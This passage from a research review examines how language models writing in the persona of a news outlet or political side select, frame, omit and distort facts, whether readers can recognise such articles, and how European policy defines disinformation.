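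The goal had much more effect on how the models presented the facts. The share of pairs in which the favourable fact came before the adverse one rose by about 11 percentage points, with ties counting as half. To measure framing, another model scored the wording of each fact as +1 if it helped the institution's aim, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it hurt. The goal raised the average score by 0.20. In one summary of a health plan, the model described an annual maximum of $8,900 as "just $8,900", and the lack of coverage outside the plan's network except in emergencies as an "emergency safety net". It also invented a claim, found in none of the supplied facts, that this restriction kept premiums low.

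The researchers also asked two people to compare 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which was which. In the 25 pairs with the highest overall distortion scores, they judged 56 percent of the time that the summary with the goal gave a more favourable impression than the facts justified. In the 25 lowest-scoring pairs, they did so 14 percent of the time. A text can evidently include nearly all the facts and still strike readers as misleading.

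However, the experiment gave the models little reason to leave anything out. Six facts of about ten words each fit easily into a short summary, while a reporter may have dozens of facts and room for only a few hundred words, and so has to omit some. The instructions also described an employer's aim rather than an outlet's editorial line. An outlet profile may affect selection more strongly, particularly if it names subjects to stress or avoid. Distortion scores were among the highest in the media scenarios, but the score averages five measures, so it does not show that the models omitted more facts there.

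Selection can also happen before a model starts writing, if it searches for its own material. When Khan and colleagues had models choose between left, centre and right articles on the same news from AllSides, the models tended to choose the left and centre ones. They also chose right-leaning stories when the researchers put the names of left or centre outlets on them, so the outlet's name partly explains their preference. The study did not assign the models an outlet to imitate, but a model that collects its own facts to write as a conservative outlet may start with material mostly selected by left and centre outlets.

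### Personas that write from memory

The models in *JANUS* wrote from supplied facts, while those in *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) wrote encyclopedia articles from memory. One part of *LLMpedia* compared left-leaning, conservative and neutral scientific personas. GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 each covered the American civil rights movement, Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia and, as a politically neutral control, ancient Babylon. Together they produced about 27,000 articles.

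Saeed and Razniewski compared the personas by counting words from 24 categories. In a sample of subjects that all the personas had covered, they found 37 significant differences in 648 comparisons. On Dutch colonization, the left-leaning persona used 5.6 more words per thousand than the conservative persona from a category that included "exploitation", "plunder" and "dispossession". The conservative persona used more development vocabulary. On civil rights, the left-leaning persona gave more prominence to grassroots organisers, and the conservative one to established institutions. The political differences disappeared for Babylon, a control subject, and two other controls, quantum physics and the anime series *One Piece*, produced only six significant differences in total.

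The personas hardly affected accuracy. Saeed and Razniewski had another model extract up to ten claims from each article and check them against Wikipedia. Precision, the share of correct claims among those the evidence supported or contradicted, never differed by more than 3.6 percentage points between any two personas for the same model and topic. A second paper on the project, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), concludes that a persona changes "what an article emphasizes, not how often it is right". In its example, three GPT-5-mini articles about the Malay people all cover the people's Austronesian origins, the Malacca and Aceh sultanates and contact with the Dutch East India Company. The left-leaning article contains 13 words from the left-leaning list, compared with two in the neutral one.

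The claim about accuracy needs qualification because precision excludes claims that the evidence could neither confirm nor refute. In Llama's articles on Dutch colonization, 35 percent of all claims were of this kind. A persona could therefore add many doubtful statements without lowering precision. Error rates were also only about 1 to 6 percent to begin with, so a difference of 3.6 points, where it occurred, would be large in relative terms.

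Word counts also don't separate selection from framing. An article may contain "plunder" because it includes an episode that the other articles omit, or because it uses a harsher word for an episode they all describe. The Malay articles look like a case of framing, since they share their main facts. But the personas also influenced the outlines and which people, places and institutions got their own articles, and that is a form of selection. Saeed and Razniewski did not measure omissions. Nobody can list all the facts a model could have chosen from when it writes from memory, and, as they point out, a fact's absence from an article does not show that the model didn't know it.

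### When selection turns into falsehood

A generated article can become the source for another, as when one site rewrites another's story. Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) simulated this with GPT-4o in *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*. They passed each of ten short news articles through chains of 30 rewrites, in which every rewriter saw only the previous version. The rewriters had 21 personas between them, including left-wing and right-wing individuals, a religious leader, a young parent, a medical expert and a politically neutral news agency.

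Maurya and colleagues used ten factual questions about each original article. After each rewrite, a model acting as auditor checked how many of them the text still answered correctly. The misinformation index is the number of questions the text no longer answered correctly, and a chain's score is the average index over its rewrites. The researchers call an average of up to 1 a "factual error", up to 3 a "lie" and anything higher "propaganda".

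When the same persona did all 30 rewrites, 66 of the 210 combinations of persona and article reached the propaganda category. Political and religious personas were among those that lost the most, while the neutral news agency and the experts lost little. In the chains that lost the most, the index typically jumped somewhere between the fifth and ninth rewrites and then stayed high. Far more chains, 179 of 210, reached the propaganda category when personas were mixed at random.

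These labels are stronger than the experiment can support, because the index counts an omitted fact the same as a false one. Suppose the auditor had one question for each of the ten facts about the bus bill. Outlet A's article omits four of them, so it would score 4 and count as propaganda, although every sentence in it is true. A balanced summary with two facts for the bill, two against and two neutral would get the same score and label. The ranking of the personas also suggests that much of the loss was not political deception. The young parent had the worst average, at 5.48, well above the sensationalist news agency. A persona that makes every story relevant to parents will lose many of the original details without necessarily saying anything false. Generated news often loses names and numbers, even without a long chain of rewrites.

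In *MPCG*, Chong, Tang and Tung (2025) ran a shorter chain with political personas. They gave claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact to a Democratic, a Republican and a moderate persona, which restated them in about 20 words over three rounds. They used a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety training because the standard model often refused. Most of the change in meaning happened in the first round. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity to the original claim was 0.64 after one round and 0.62 after three.

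This differs from the delayed jump in Maurya and colleagues' worst chains, possibly because Chong and colleagues' model could see the original claim and its background in every round. Their experiment doesn't establish how often restating a claim made it false, because two-thirds of the original claims were already false or only half true, and a small language model assigned the truth labels to the new ones.

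Omissions could still lead to falsehoods when each writer in a chain sees only the previous version. If one rewrite drops "in a trial city" from the sentence about bus ridership, the next writer cannot know that the 30 percent rise was local. A left-leaning persona might then present the rise as proof that free buses work everywhere. Neither experiment measured how often this happens. To find out, researchers would have to classify each lost fact as omitted, distorted or replaced with an invented one, and record the rewrite where the loss occurred.

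## What it means for an article to read as a given outlet's

Someone who says that a model's story in the persona of Fox News reads just like Fox could mean that it seems human-written, that readers recognise it as right-wing, or that readers would name Fox News, rather than another outlet, as its source. Any one of these can be true when the other two are false.

Gupta and colleagues' short excerpts passed as human writing, but readers did little better than chance at identifying their political side. The opposite is true of two generated articles in *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, by Kennedy and colleagues. Both have the headline "How to Focus in a Manic Market", but one is in the persona of a socialist journalist and the other in that of a capitalist. The socialist article blames unstable markets on the pursuit of profit, while the capitalist article calls them an opportunity. Few readers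 would confuse the two positions, but the articles open with clichés of chatbot writing, "In today's global economy" and "In the ever-evolving landscape of global finance".

Readers can also recognize an article as a given outlet's when it neither passes as human-written nor shows a political leaning. A generated football report might copy a newspaper's spelling and headline style so closely that regular readers can name the paper, even though the report has no politics in it and its sentences are repetitive enough to show that a machine wrote it.

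### Passing as human-written

In the usual test, readers see unlabeled human-written and generated articles of similar length on similar subjects, and say whether a person or a model wrote each one. If both kinds are equally common, random guessing is right half the time.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people through a website. Participants read short news fragments and used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate whether a machine or a human wrote the fragment, whether the news was fake or legitimate, and how familiar they were with the topic. In many earlier tests, participants judged only whether an article was real or fake, which confuses authorship with truth, since a machine can write a true story. Six models, from GPT-4o down to the much smaller Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, generated the machine-written fragments from prompts with personas.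 The human-written fragments came from established news outlets and databases of known misinformation.

The average authorship ratings of human and generated fragments differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. If there were no true difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in 38 percent of such studies (p = .38). Each model's average rating fell between 44 and 55 on the slider, and the small models did about as well as the large ones. Loth and colleagues conclude that "humans cannot reliably tell".

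But failing to find a difference does not show that none exists. To show that, researchers would choose in advance the smallest difference that matters and check whether the data rule it out. Loth and colleagues had little data for such a check, because about 98 percent of their fragments were machine-written. If the judgments were spread evenly over the fragments, only about 46 judgments concerned human writing, which by a rough calculation is too few to rule out a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The published counts also conflict. Loth and colleagues write that every participant judged at least five fragments, which for 1,054 people would make at least 5,270 judgments, more than twice the reported total.

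An average can also hide people who are good at the task. In *Can Humans Tell?*, participants who reported more familiarity with fake news judged authorship more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35. Experience with language models seems to matter even more. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five people who often used such models for writing judged 300 articles, and their combined verdict was wrong on only one. People who rarely or never used the models did poorly but were confident.

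A more recent experiment points the same way, although it had only one reader and no news. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), an informed reader judged 120 introductions to research papers, half of them written by Anthropic's model Claude, without knowing the proportion. The reader classified 108 correctly, mistaking six generated introductions for human ones and six human ones for generated. The reader identified all 30 introductions generated from a prompt with guidance on how human researchers structure such a text, but only 24 of the 30 generated from a basic prompt. If news works the same way, a detailed outlet profile could make an article read more like the outlet's but less like a human's.

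Most readers are worse than these experts at recognising AI-written text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists several groups who did no better than chance or only slightly better. In one study it covers, 63 university lecturers recognised 57 percent of the AI-written academic excerpts and 64 percent of the human-written ones. Generated text can evidently pass as human-written with inexperienced readers, but not with everyone.

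### Recognising the leaning

Researchers test whether an article has a recognisable leaning by removing the outlet's name and asking people, or a classifier, which side the article favours. *Fair and Balanced?*, by Budak, Goel and Rao, used 749 online judges to classify 10,502 political articles from 15 American outlets. Two people rated each article, and only one of them saw the outlet's name.

In a similar test, Kennedy and colleagues' annotators identified the intended stance of generated economic articles 75 percent of the time. Their accuracy ranged from 63 percent for Gemma's articles to 87 percent for those of Microsoft's Phi-4. The ten annotators were postgraduate researchers in computing and related fields, and they worked from written guidelines with examples from real news, so casual readers might do worse. Masking giveaway words may also have helped them, because an article with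 many blanks is unlikely to be neutral. Still, most of these articles clearly conveyed the stance in the prompt.

The figure should be compared with results for human-written news, which is harder to classify than one might expect. Cao and Wang (2021), in *Inference Time Style Control for Summarization*, showed readers pairs of headlines on the same story, one from a left-leaning publisher and one from a right-leaning one. Readers saw a political difference in only 60.8 percent of the pairs. They labelled 73.3 percent of those correctly, or about 45 percent of all pairs. One pair that illustrates the difficulty is "obama offers new executive actions on gun control", from the left-leaning publisher, and "administration announces new gun control measures, targets military surplus imports", from the right-leaning one.

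Cao and Wang generated pairs by using a classifier to push a summarization model's wording to the left or right. Readers saw a difference in 42.5 percent of these pairs and then labelled the sides correctly 53.9 percent of the time, which is close to chance. The test used only 80 stories and a model that predates today's chatbots. The result for human-written headlines is more useful now, because it limits what we can expect of an imitation. If readers often miss the leaning of real headlines, a generated headline can be a good copy without being recognisable.

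That limit applies to headlines, however, and whole articles give readers much more to go on. Socialism and capitalism are also further apart than most American newspapers are from each other. Kennedy and colleagues' higher figure therefore doesn't show that models convey a leaning better than journalists do. It may partly reflect exaggeration by the models. A generated article that everyone places on the right could be a poor imitation of a newspaper whose own articles are hard to place.

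### When a model is the judge

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often ask a model to rate an article's political leaning instead. The results can be circular. Suppose a model associates right-wing news with the phrase "illegal aliens". It uses the phrase when told to write as a right-wing outlet, then counts the phrase as evidence of a right-wing slant when asked to rate the article. The rating shows that the model is consistent, but not that readers would notice the slant or that any right-wing newspaper writes this way. Using a different model as the judge only partly solves this, because models learn from much of the same text.

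In Cao and Wang's experiment, a classifier and human readers differed widely on how clearly headlines showed their intended leaning. The classifier that guided the wording also appears to have scored the results. It gave the steered headlines about 31 out of 100 for the intended leaning, compared with 19 for headlines from the unmodified model. Human readers, who judged headlines for a different set of stories, could barely tell which side each headline favored.

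In most of Kennedy and colleagues' experiments, each model judged articles it had written itself. The team also had models and annotators pick the neutral article out of three with the same headline. The models were right 68 to 85 percent of the time, but their agreement with the annotators, corrected for chance, was only 0.40 to 0.47. A model that is good at recognising its instructions in a text may still judge the text differently from people, although disagreement among the annotators could also have lowered these figures.

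A judge that knows the outlet's name may rely mostly on the name instead of the article. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2025), a language model estimated the ideology of YouTube videos from their titles. When the researchers added the channel's name, the model changed its labels to match the channel's politics, even for non-political news whose titles showed no leaning.

Removing the name does not fully solve the problem. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, warn that a classifier can learn each outlet's writing style and the leaning that goes with it, without learning anything about politics. They therefore tested their classifiers on 12 outlets absent from the training data. They also trained the classifier to ignore clues to an article's source and to treat articles with the same leaning as similar even when they came from different outlets. Without such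 precautions, a high "right-wing" score for an article in the persona of Fox News might only mean that the language model has copied a habit of Fox's writers.

*Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media* (Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues, 2026) uses a better design. Two experts rated thousands of articles on a seven-point scale without seeing the outlet's name, and a research assistant reviewed the articles when the experts disagreed about which political side they favored. The team then trained a language model on 3,033 of these ratings and masked the outlet's name in every article the model judged. On articles held back for testing, training raised the correlation between the model's ratings and the experts' from 0.50 to 0.71. A general-purpose model without this training, like the judges in most of the experiments on generated news, may therefore be a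 rather poor substitute for a human reader.

### Does an outlet have a single voice?

Even a perfect measure of slant would often fail to identify an article's outlet. In Braghieri and colleagues' data, 70 percent of the variation in slant was between articles in the same outlet. At both the New York Times and Fox News, at least half the articles were neutral or leaned against the outlet's usual side. Much of the strong slant was in opinion pieces. Of these, 43 percent scored at least 2 out of 3 in either direction, compared with 2 percent of other articles. An instruction to write like Fox News is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies news or opinion.

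Baly and colleagues' data seem to contradict this, since only 3 percent of their 34,737 articles were labeled differently from their outlet. But the labels came from AllSides, which used only three and selects articles to show how each side covers a story. Its collection probably underrepresents an outlet's routine and untypical articles.

Some of the variation in slant comes from the journalists. Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026), in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, used about 9 million articles from 279 American newspapers to study how reporters' slant changes when they switch employers. They measured slant with a classifier trained to predict whether a Republican or a Democratic politician had shared an article on Twitter. On average, journalists who moved closed 77 percent of the gap between the old outlet's average slant and the new one's, and the change came with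 their first articles at the new outlet. If slant depended only on the outlet, they would have closed the whole gap.

Boxell and colleagues describe an article's slant as a compromise between two preferences:

slant = (β · journalist's preference + outlet's preference) / (β + 1)

Closing 77 percent of the gap corresponds to a β of about 0.29, so the outlet's preference counts more than three times as much as the journalist's. Journalists carry the remaining quarter or so with them. Chicago Booth's *The People Behind the Headlines*, an account of an earlier version of the research, calls this "a significant portion". It may not all be ideology, because a reporter may also keep the same sources and area of expertise.

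An earlier study, *Do Journalists Drive Media Slant?* (Srinivasan, 2021), found instead that journalists' slant did not, on average, change with the outlet. It compared the work of 1,091 journalists who had written for more than one of eight outlets. But most of their moves were between outlets with similar slants, where a change would be hard to detect. Reporters and columnists who covered politics adapted almost completely to the outlet's slant. Both studies suggest that the outlet has more influence than the journalist on the slant of political news, where partisan personas matter most.

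An outlet thus has its own political voice, but it shows mainly in the average of many articles. An outlet may be easier to recognise by its style, which these studies of slant did not measure. The classifiers that worried Baly and colleagues learned outlets' styles, so those styles must have been recognisable.

### Naming the outlet

To test whether a generated article reads as a particular outlet's, researchers would have to remove names and bylines and ask readers who know several outlets which one published it. The readers would also need to classify real articles from each outlet as a baseline. With five outlets, random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. If readers attributed 45 percent of both real Fox News articles and generated imitations to Fox, the imitations would be as recognisable as the originals. If they instead attributed 80 percent of the imitations to Fox, the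 model would probably be exaggerating Fox's style.

How easily readers can identify an outlet also depends on which outlets are included. The eight that the models imitated for *DACTYL* include both The Times and its sister paper The Sunday Times, which readers would find much harder to tell apart than The Times and Fox News. At least two of the outlets should share a political leaning, or readers could identify each one by its politics alone.

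None of the experiments described so far included such a test, so they don't show whether a model can pass for a particular newspaper. They do show that a model can write articles with a leaning that attentive readers recognise, as Kennedy and colleagues' annotators usually did. There is good evidence that generated articles pass as human-written when the texts are short and the readers inexperienced, but people who know how these models write can often recognise them.

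## How generated articles differ from human-written news

Researchers need generated and human-written articles about the same events to see what a model changes when it writes as a newspaper. *Imitating AI agents increase diversity in homogeneous information environments* (Johansen and Baumann, 2025) makes this comparison for the Danish press. It is an expanded version of the Danish rewriting study whose prompts named real outlets. Johansen and Baumann collected nearly everything that Danish news organisations published online in 2022 and used a program to sort it into events, such as one football match or the reactions to one terrorist attack. After they removed the longest and shortest articles and those that belonged to no clear event, 104,761 articles about 9,267 events remained.

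Johansen and Baumann then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout rewrite part of the year's news. Each generated article replaced one that a real outlet had published. The researchers named that outlet's website in the prompt and asked for its usual style, but took the facts from other articles about the same event. The model either rewrote one randomly chosen article (single-source imitation) or combined two (multi-source imitation). The researchers replaced 10, 25 or 50 percent of the articles in this way and compared each altered version of the Danish press with the real one.

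### What the rewrites lost

A program counted the words, the numerals and the names of people, organisations and places in every article. Another scored its sentiment from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The analysis allowed for the fact that some events involve more names and numbers than others. These are the differences between generated and human-written articles, in standard deviations:

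| | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | −0.37 | −0.23 | −0.27 |
| Numbers | −0.70 | −0.76 | −0.71 |
| Length | −0.09 (could be chance) | +0.25 | +0.96 |
| Sentiment | +0.30 | +0.28 | +0.19 |

The biggest consistent difference is that generated articles contain fewer numbers. If the counts followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.7 standard deviations would mean that the average generated article had fewer numbers than about three-quarters of the human-written ones. DeepSeek's articles were much longer than the journalists' but still contained fewer names and numbers. Some of the gap in numbers may come from the counting method, because the program recognised only numerals. Changing "12" to "twelve" in a rewrite would lower the count without removing any information.

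Johansen and Baumann describe the generated articles as more extreme in sentiment and more emotionally charged, but the coefficients in the table support a weaker claim. Because the scale runs from negative to positive, the coefficients show that the articles became more positive on average, which would make a report on a disaster milder. If sentiment had become more extreme in both directions, it should also have varied more among articles about the same event. The estimates point that way, but only DeepSeek's is statistically significant at the usual threshold, and only narrowly.

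To find out whether the rewrites replaced the missing details with others, the researchers compared each one with its source:

loss = (names in the source but not in the rewrite) / (all names in the source)

gain = (names in the rewrite but not in the source) / (all names in the rewrite)

Johansen and Baumann measured the share of names in the sources that the rewrites lost and the share of names in the rewrites that were new, and did the same for numbers. If a source has ten names and the rewrite keeps six and adds one, the loss is 40 percent (four of ten) and the gain is 14 percent (one of seven). Loss was higher than gain for all three models and both kinds of imitation. It was also higher with two sources than with one, partly because two articles contain more names than one article of normal length can hold. The measure also counts a name as lost when the rewrite replaces it with a job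 title. Johansen and Baumann did not check whether the added details were true.

The models in *JANUS* kept nearly every fact, but they had only six short facts to summarise, while the Danish rewrites started from whole news articles. The loss in the Danish experiment also occurred without any instruction to favour a political side, so a generated article in the persona of a conservative newspaper may omit an inconvenient figure for reasons unrelated to the persona.

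Model rewrites also add fewer new details than separate reporting does. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) measured how many of the names and other details in one text were missing from another. Depending on the model, between 81 and 91 percent of rewrites fell below a fixed threshold for new details, compared with 5 percent of other news reports. Many of those reports turned out to be about different events, which exaggerates the contrast. Rewrites would still be expected to add less, because a model that has only the first reporter's article can't interview someone new, as a second reporter could.

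Generated articles about the same event were also more alike than human-written ones. The number of names varied less for all three models, by about half a standard deviation. Length varied much less for GPT-4o and Llama, but not reliably less for DeepSeek. Numbers and sentiment did not vary less.

### Variety across the press

If generated articles resemble one another, replacing journalists' articles with them should make the press more uniform. In the Danish simulation, this depended on how similar the outlets already were.

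Johansen and Baumann measured likeness with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meaning and wording get similar lists. For two articles with embeddings a and b, the cosine similarity is

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity score equals 1 if the lists point in the same direction and is near 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers computed it for every pair of articles about the same event from different outlets. They averaged the scores for each article, then averaged those results across all articles. A lower final average means that coverage varies more between outlets.

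The real Danish press scored 0.79. Many of its outlets print material from the national news agency, Ritzau, so their articles are often close copies of each other. Without the articles that relied on Ritzau, the score fell to 0.70. The researchers ran the simulation both with and without those articles.

In the full press, including agency material, generated articles made coverage more varied. When generated articles, each rewritten from one source, replaced 10 percent of the articles, a GPT-4o article was 0.049 less similar to the other coverage of its event than a human-written article was. The difference was 0.044 for Llama and 0.097 for DeepSeek. In the press without agency material, single-source rewrites made coverage more uniform, and this effect grew with their share. Multi-source rewrites still made it more varied.

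Johansen and Baumann explain this with the metaphor of a gravity well, in which each model's articles are pulled towards its typical way of writing. If ten outlets print almost the same agency story, the model's version differs from them and adds variety. If the ten outlets have each written their own story, the model's version falls somewhere among them and replaces an unusual article with an average one. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it separately. A simpler cause probably contributes too. A rewrite based on one competitor's article leaves out whatever the replaced outlet had found out for itself, so there is one fewer independent account of the event.

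According to the coefficients for GPT-4o, the gap of 0.049 disappears almost exactly when generated articles make up half of the full press. At the same share in the press without agency material, the gap reverses, and a GPT-4o article is about 0.014 more similar to the rest than a human-written one.

Where variety increased in the altered press, it was in the wording. Its articles described the same events in more ways, but with fewer of the names and numbers that a reader could use to check a story.

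Real news shows little sign so far of a more uniform vocabulary. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, by Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, compared English online articles from 2018 and 2024. Words typical of language models had become more common, but one measure of lexical diversity rose and two hardly changed. This doesn't refute the simulation, in which models wrote up to half the news and the outcome measured was similarity between articles, not the range of words.

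### Grammar and style

Generated and human-written news also differ in sentence structure, which has less to do with the facts of a story. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025) compared the opening paragraphs of New York Times articles from late 2023 and early 2024 with paragraphs that six base models wrote from only the headline and the first three words. They used a computer grammar of English to analyse every sentence into constructions from a list of about 300.

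To measure how evenly a writer uses the available constructions, they computed the Shannon index,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of construction i among all those used. The Times scored 3.34 and the models between 3.22 and 3.28. This is equivalent to choosing among 28 equally common constructions for the Times and 25 to 27 for the models, so the difference is small, but a statistical test found it reliable. In 25,000 sentences, Times journalists added a descriptive phrase of the type "his critics, mostly unnamed" 826 times, while the models averaged 434. The models asked more questions, 428 against 268. Differences in individual constructions like these are less certain, because none remained significant after a correction for the large number of comparisons.

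Zamaraeva and colleagues also compared 12 individual Times journalists with each other and with the models. The journalists differed more from one another than they typically did from the models, and the models barely differed from one another. A model's grammar therefore resembles an average of the newspaper's staff. A single generated paragraph can fall well within the range of what the Times prints, but a hundred would vary less than a hundred by its journalists.

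In *Echoes of Automation*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used three AI-text detectors to check about 16,800 opinion pieces published by 25 American, British and Canadian newspapers between 2020 and 2024. They counted a piece as AI-written if at least two detectors flagged it. After ChatGPT came out, the flagged share rose about tenfold at local outlets and much less at major ones. Most of the earlier flags were presumably errors, so the tenfold rise started from a very low level.

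Ansari and colleagues compared style using about 600 paragraphs that one detector had classified most confidently as AI-written or human. The AI-written paragraphs contained an average of 5.33 names of people, nationalities and groups, compared with 6.56 in the human ones. They also contained more adjectives and other modifiers. But the counts of function words, modifiers, and nouns with punctuation were all 23 or 24 percent higher, as they would be if the AI-written paragraphs were simply longer. In that case, the rate of modifiers was nearly the same in both groups, and the rate of names was about a third lower in the AI-written paragraphs.

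The team's claim that AI made the vocabulary richer is doubtful because it relies on a rise in Brunet's index. Under the usual definition of that index, a higher value means a poorer vocabulary. The whole comparison is also uncertain because a detector chose the paragraphs and nobody confirmed who wrote them. The flagged paragraphs may have few names only because the detector tends to flag text with few names. The study is best taken as weak support for the Danish result, in which the authorship was certain.

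### Model, prompt or missing material

The Danish prompt probably caused part of the loss of information. It asked for a "verbose" and "expansive" article with the same number of words as the original, and a wordier text of the same length has less room for facts. Johansen and Baumann tried a second prompt on GPT-4o that did not ask for wordiness and explicitly told the model to keep the facts. The effects on variety were much the same, but they did not report separate counts of names and numbers for this prompt, so the loss of information might be considerably smaller with a plainer request.

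The articles also vary with temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. The main experiment used 0.7. At 1.2, GPT-4o included fewer names and numbers, while lower temperatures made little difference.

A shortage of source material cannot explain the Danish result, because every rewrite had at least one complete article to draw on, but it may explain a good deal in other experiments. A Times journalist has interviewed people, while a model given a headline and three words has no record of any interviews. It can either stay vague or make something up, and models differ in which they do. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, repeated the Times comparison with newer models and found that GPT-4o hardly ever quoted anyone. They suspect that this comes from training meant to reduce false statements. In *Domain Regeneration*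 (2025), two generations of Llama instead added quotations from famous people, including Warren Buffett and David Cameron, to news stories that had few or none.

The generated headlines in *LLM-Generated Negative News Headlines Dataset* (2025) contained almost no proper nouns, although the study compared these negative headlines with news of all kinds. Articles on Storm-1516's fake French sites are also vague and contain few quotations. These traits could come from a cautious model or from an operator who supplied no facts, and readers cannot tell which from the text alone.

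Some distortion seems to come from the models, or at least from how they understand the task of writing news. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), models rewrote scientific findings as news. Depending on the model, 44 to 75 percent of the rewrites changed how certain the finding sounded, compared with 24 percent of articles by human science writers. The paper treats the comparison as a rough check, because the people and the models worked under different conditions.

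The less varied grammar is most clearly due to the models, because Zamaraeva and colleagues gave their base models no instructions about style, and a writer does not need facts to vary sentence structure. The lack of names and numbers is harder to attribute. Researchers could separate the causes by giving a journalist and a model the same complete notes and the same plain request, but none of these experiments did so.

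### Newer models

The models in the Danish study are no longer current, and those in the first Times comparison are much older. Gude and colleagues also tested a newer set of instruction-tuned models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, an updated Mistral and three sizes of Qwen 2.5. These models wrote opening paragraphs for Times headlines from early 2025. Their grammar was even less varied than that of the 2023 models, and their vocabulary was narrower too. Most of the older models had used a wider range of word types than the Times, but the newer ones avoided names, dates and measurements. Only 1 to 4 percent of the newer models' sentences had 15 words or fewer, compared with 32 percent of the journalists' sentences.

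Some signs of machine writing changed from one set of models to the next. The 2023 models used fewer participial clauses than the Times, but their successors often use one type, as in "it crashed, killing all on board". Average sentence length also went from shorter than journalists' to longer. Gude and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to instruction tuning, but their prompts had changed as well. The base models were given a text to continue, while the newer ones were asked for a short paragraph by a professional journalist.

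Tests of 2026 models still find measurable differences. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) generated 2,500 texts with each of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, in five subject areas. A classifier could distinguish both models' texts from human writing by stylistic features such as vocabulary range, though the most useful features differed between the models. According to the paper's title, text that a model has only edited does not have a consistent footprint.

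In the most recent study, *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked each of 34 models to write 25 articles, matching the topics and lengths of news articles that 17 outlets had published in October 2026. The newest of the models was released that same month. The models also wrote short stories and opinion pieces. The team then asked several leading models to name the company whose model wrote each text and explain the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98 percent of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models.

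Models' explanations of why they recognised a text describe distinct habits in each company's news writing. OpenAI's models hedge, point out gaps in the evidence and stay generic where others supply specifics. Google's invent named sources and quotations, and reuse the same common names for the invented people. Anthropic's gather reactions from several sides and give the people they quote suspiciously polished lines. These explanations are weaker evidence than counts of these features would be, and the models that wrote the articles had only a topic to work from, which encourages both vagueness and invention. Still, they suggest that a lack of names no longer reliably describes generated news, if it ever did, since an article full of names may have come from a different company's model.

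Desai and colleagues did not ask the models to imitate an outlet, and none of these later tests repeated the Danish counts of lost names and numbers. It is therefore unknown whether a 2026 model would lose as many when rewriting a story in the persona of a named newspaper.

### What readers notice

In June 2025, Johansen and Baumann had a polling company show 1,201 Danes two short excerpts about the same event, one by a journalist and one by GPT-4o. Respondents could answer that the first, the second, both or neither was AI-generated. They chose a wrong answer more often than the right one, which means little by itself because someone guessing at random would be wrong three times out of four. Their most common mistake, identifying the journalist's excerpt as the generated one, is more telling.

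The survey had a large, roughly representative sample of Danish adults, but it used only five pairs of excerpts, and each respondent saw one pair. A stilted sentence by one of the five journalists could have shifted the result. The survey shows that some excerpts by GPT-4o can pass for a Danish journalist's work, but it does not give a dependable rate for generated news in general. Loth and colleagues' participants also did poorly, and practice did not seem to help, since their accuracy declined after about 30 texts in a row.

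Readers in such tests are unlikely to notice what the measurements detect, because someone who sees a single excerpt doesn't know which names and numbers were in the source, or that the same model has written fifty other articles with equally long sentences.

The Danes also rated how similar the two excerpts were, from 0 to 10. Across the five pairs, the average rating rose by about 0.3 points for each 0.1 increase in cosine similarity. At that rate, the 0.049 difference between GPT-4o's articles and other coverage would be about 0.15 points on the readers' scale. Johansen and Baumann could measure such a small difference because they compared more than 45 million pairs of articles, but a reader with two articles would probably not notice it.

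## When a true but one-sided article is disinformation

An article can mislead its readers without containing a false sentence. In the invented bus example, Outlet A left out that the bill had only two years of funding, so its readers might conclude that buses would be free permanently. Outlet B left out the rise in ridership, so its readers might conclude that the trial had achieved nothing. Researchers and governments disagree about whether such articles are disinformation, mainly because they disagree about whether disinformation has to be false and whether someone has to intend the deception.

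### Does the content have to be false?

*Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (Bleyer-Simon and Reviglio, 2024) compares the three definitions that have most influenced European policy, including policy on very large online platforms (VLOPs). The oldest, which the communication researchers Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan wrote for the Council of Europe in 2017, defines disinformation as false information that someone creates or spreads to cause harm. Misinformation is false but not meant to harm, and malinformation is genuine information, such as private details about a person, that someone shares to cause harm. Under this scheme, neither article about the bus bill can be disinformation, because both are true.

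An expert group that advised the European Commission widened the definition in 2018 to include inaccurate and misleading information. The Commission's *Tackling online disinformation* (2018) then defined disinformation as "verifiably false or misleading information" that is spread for economic gain or to deceive the public and may cause public harm. A true article can be misleading, so it could qualify, but the Commission excludes reporting errors, satire and parody, and "clearly identified partisan news and commentary". The definition is also hard to apply if "verifiably" modifies "misleading" as well as "false". Verifying that a selection of facts is misleading is harder than verifying that a figure is wrong, because the fact-checker has to know what the writer left out.

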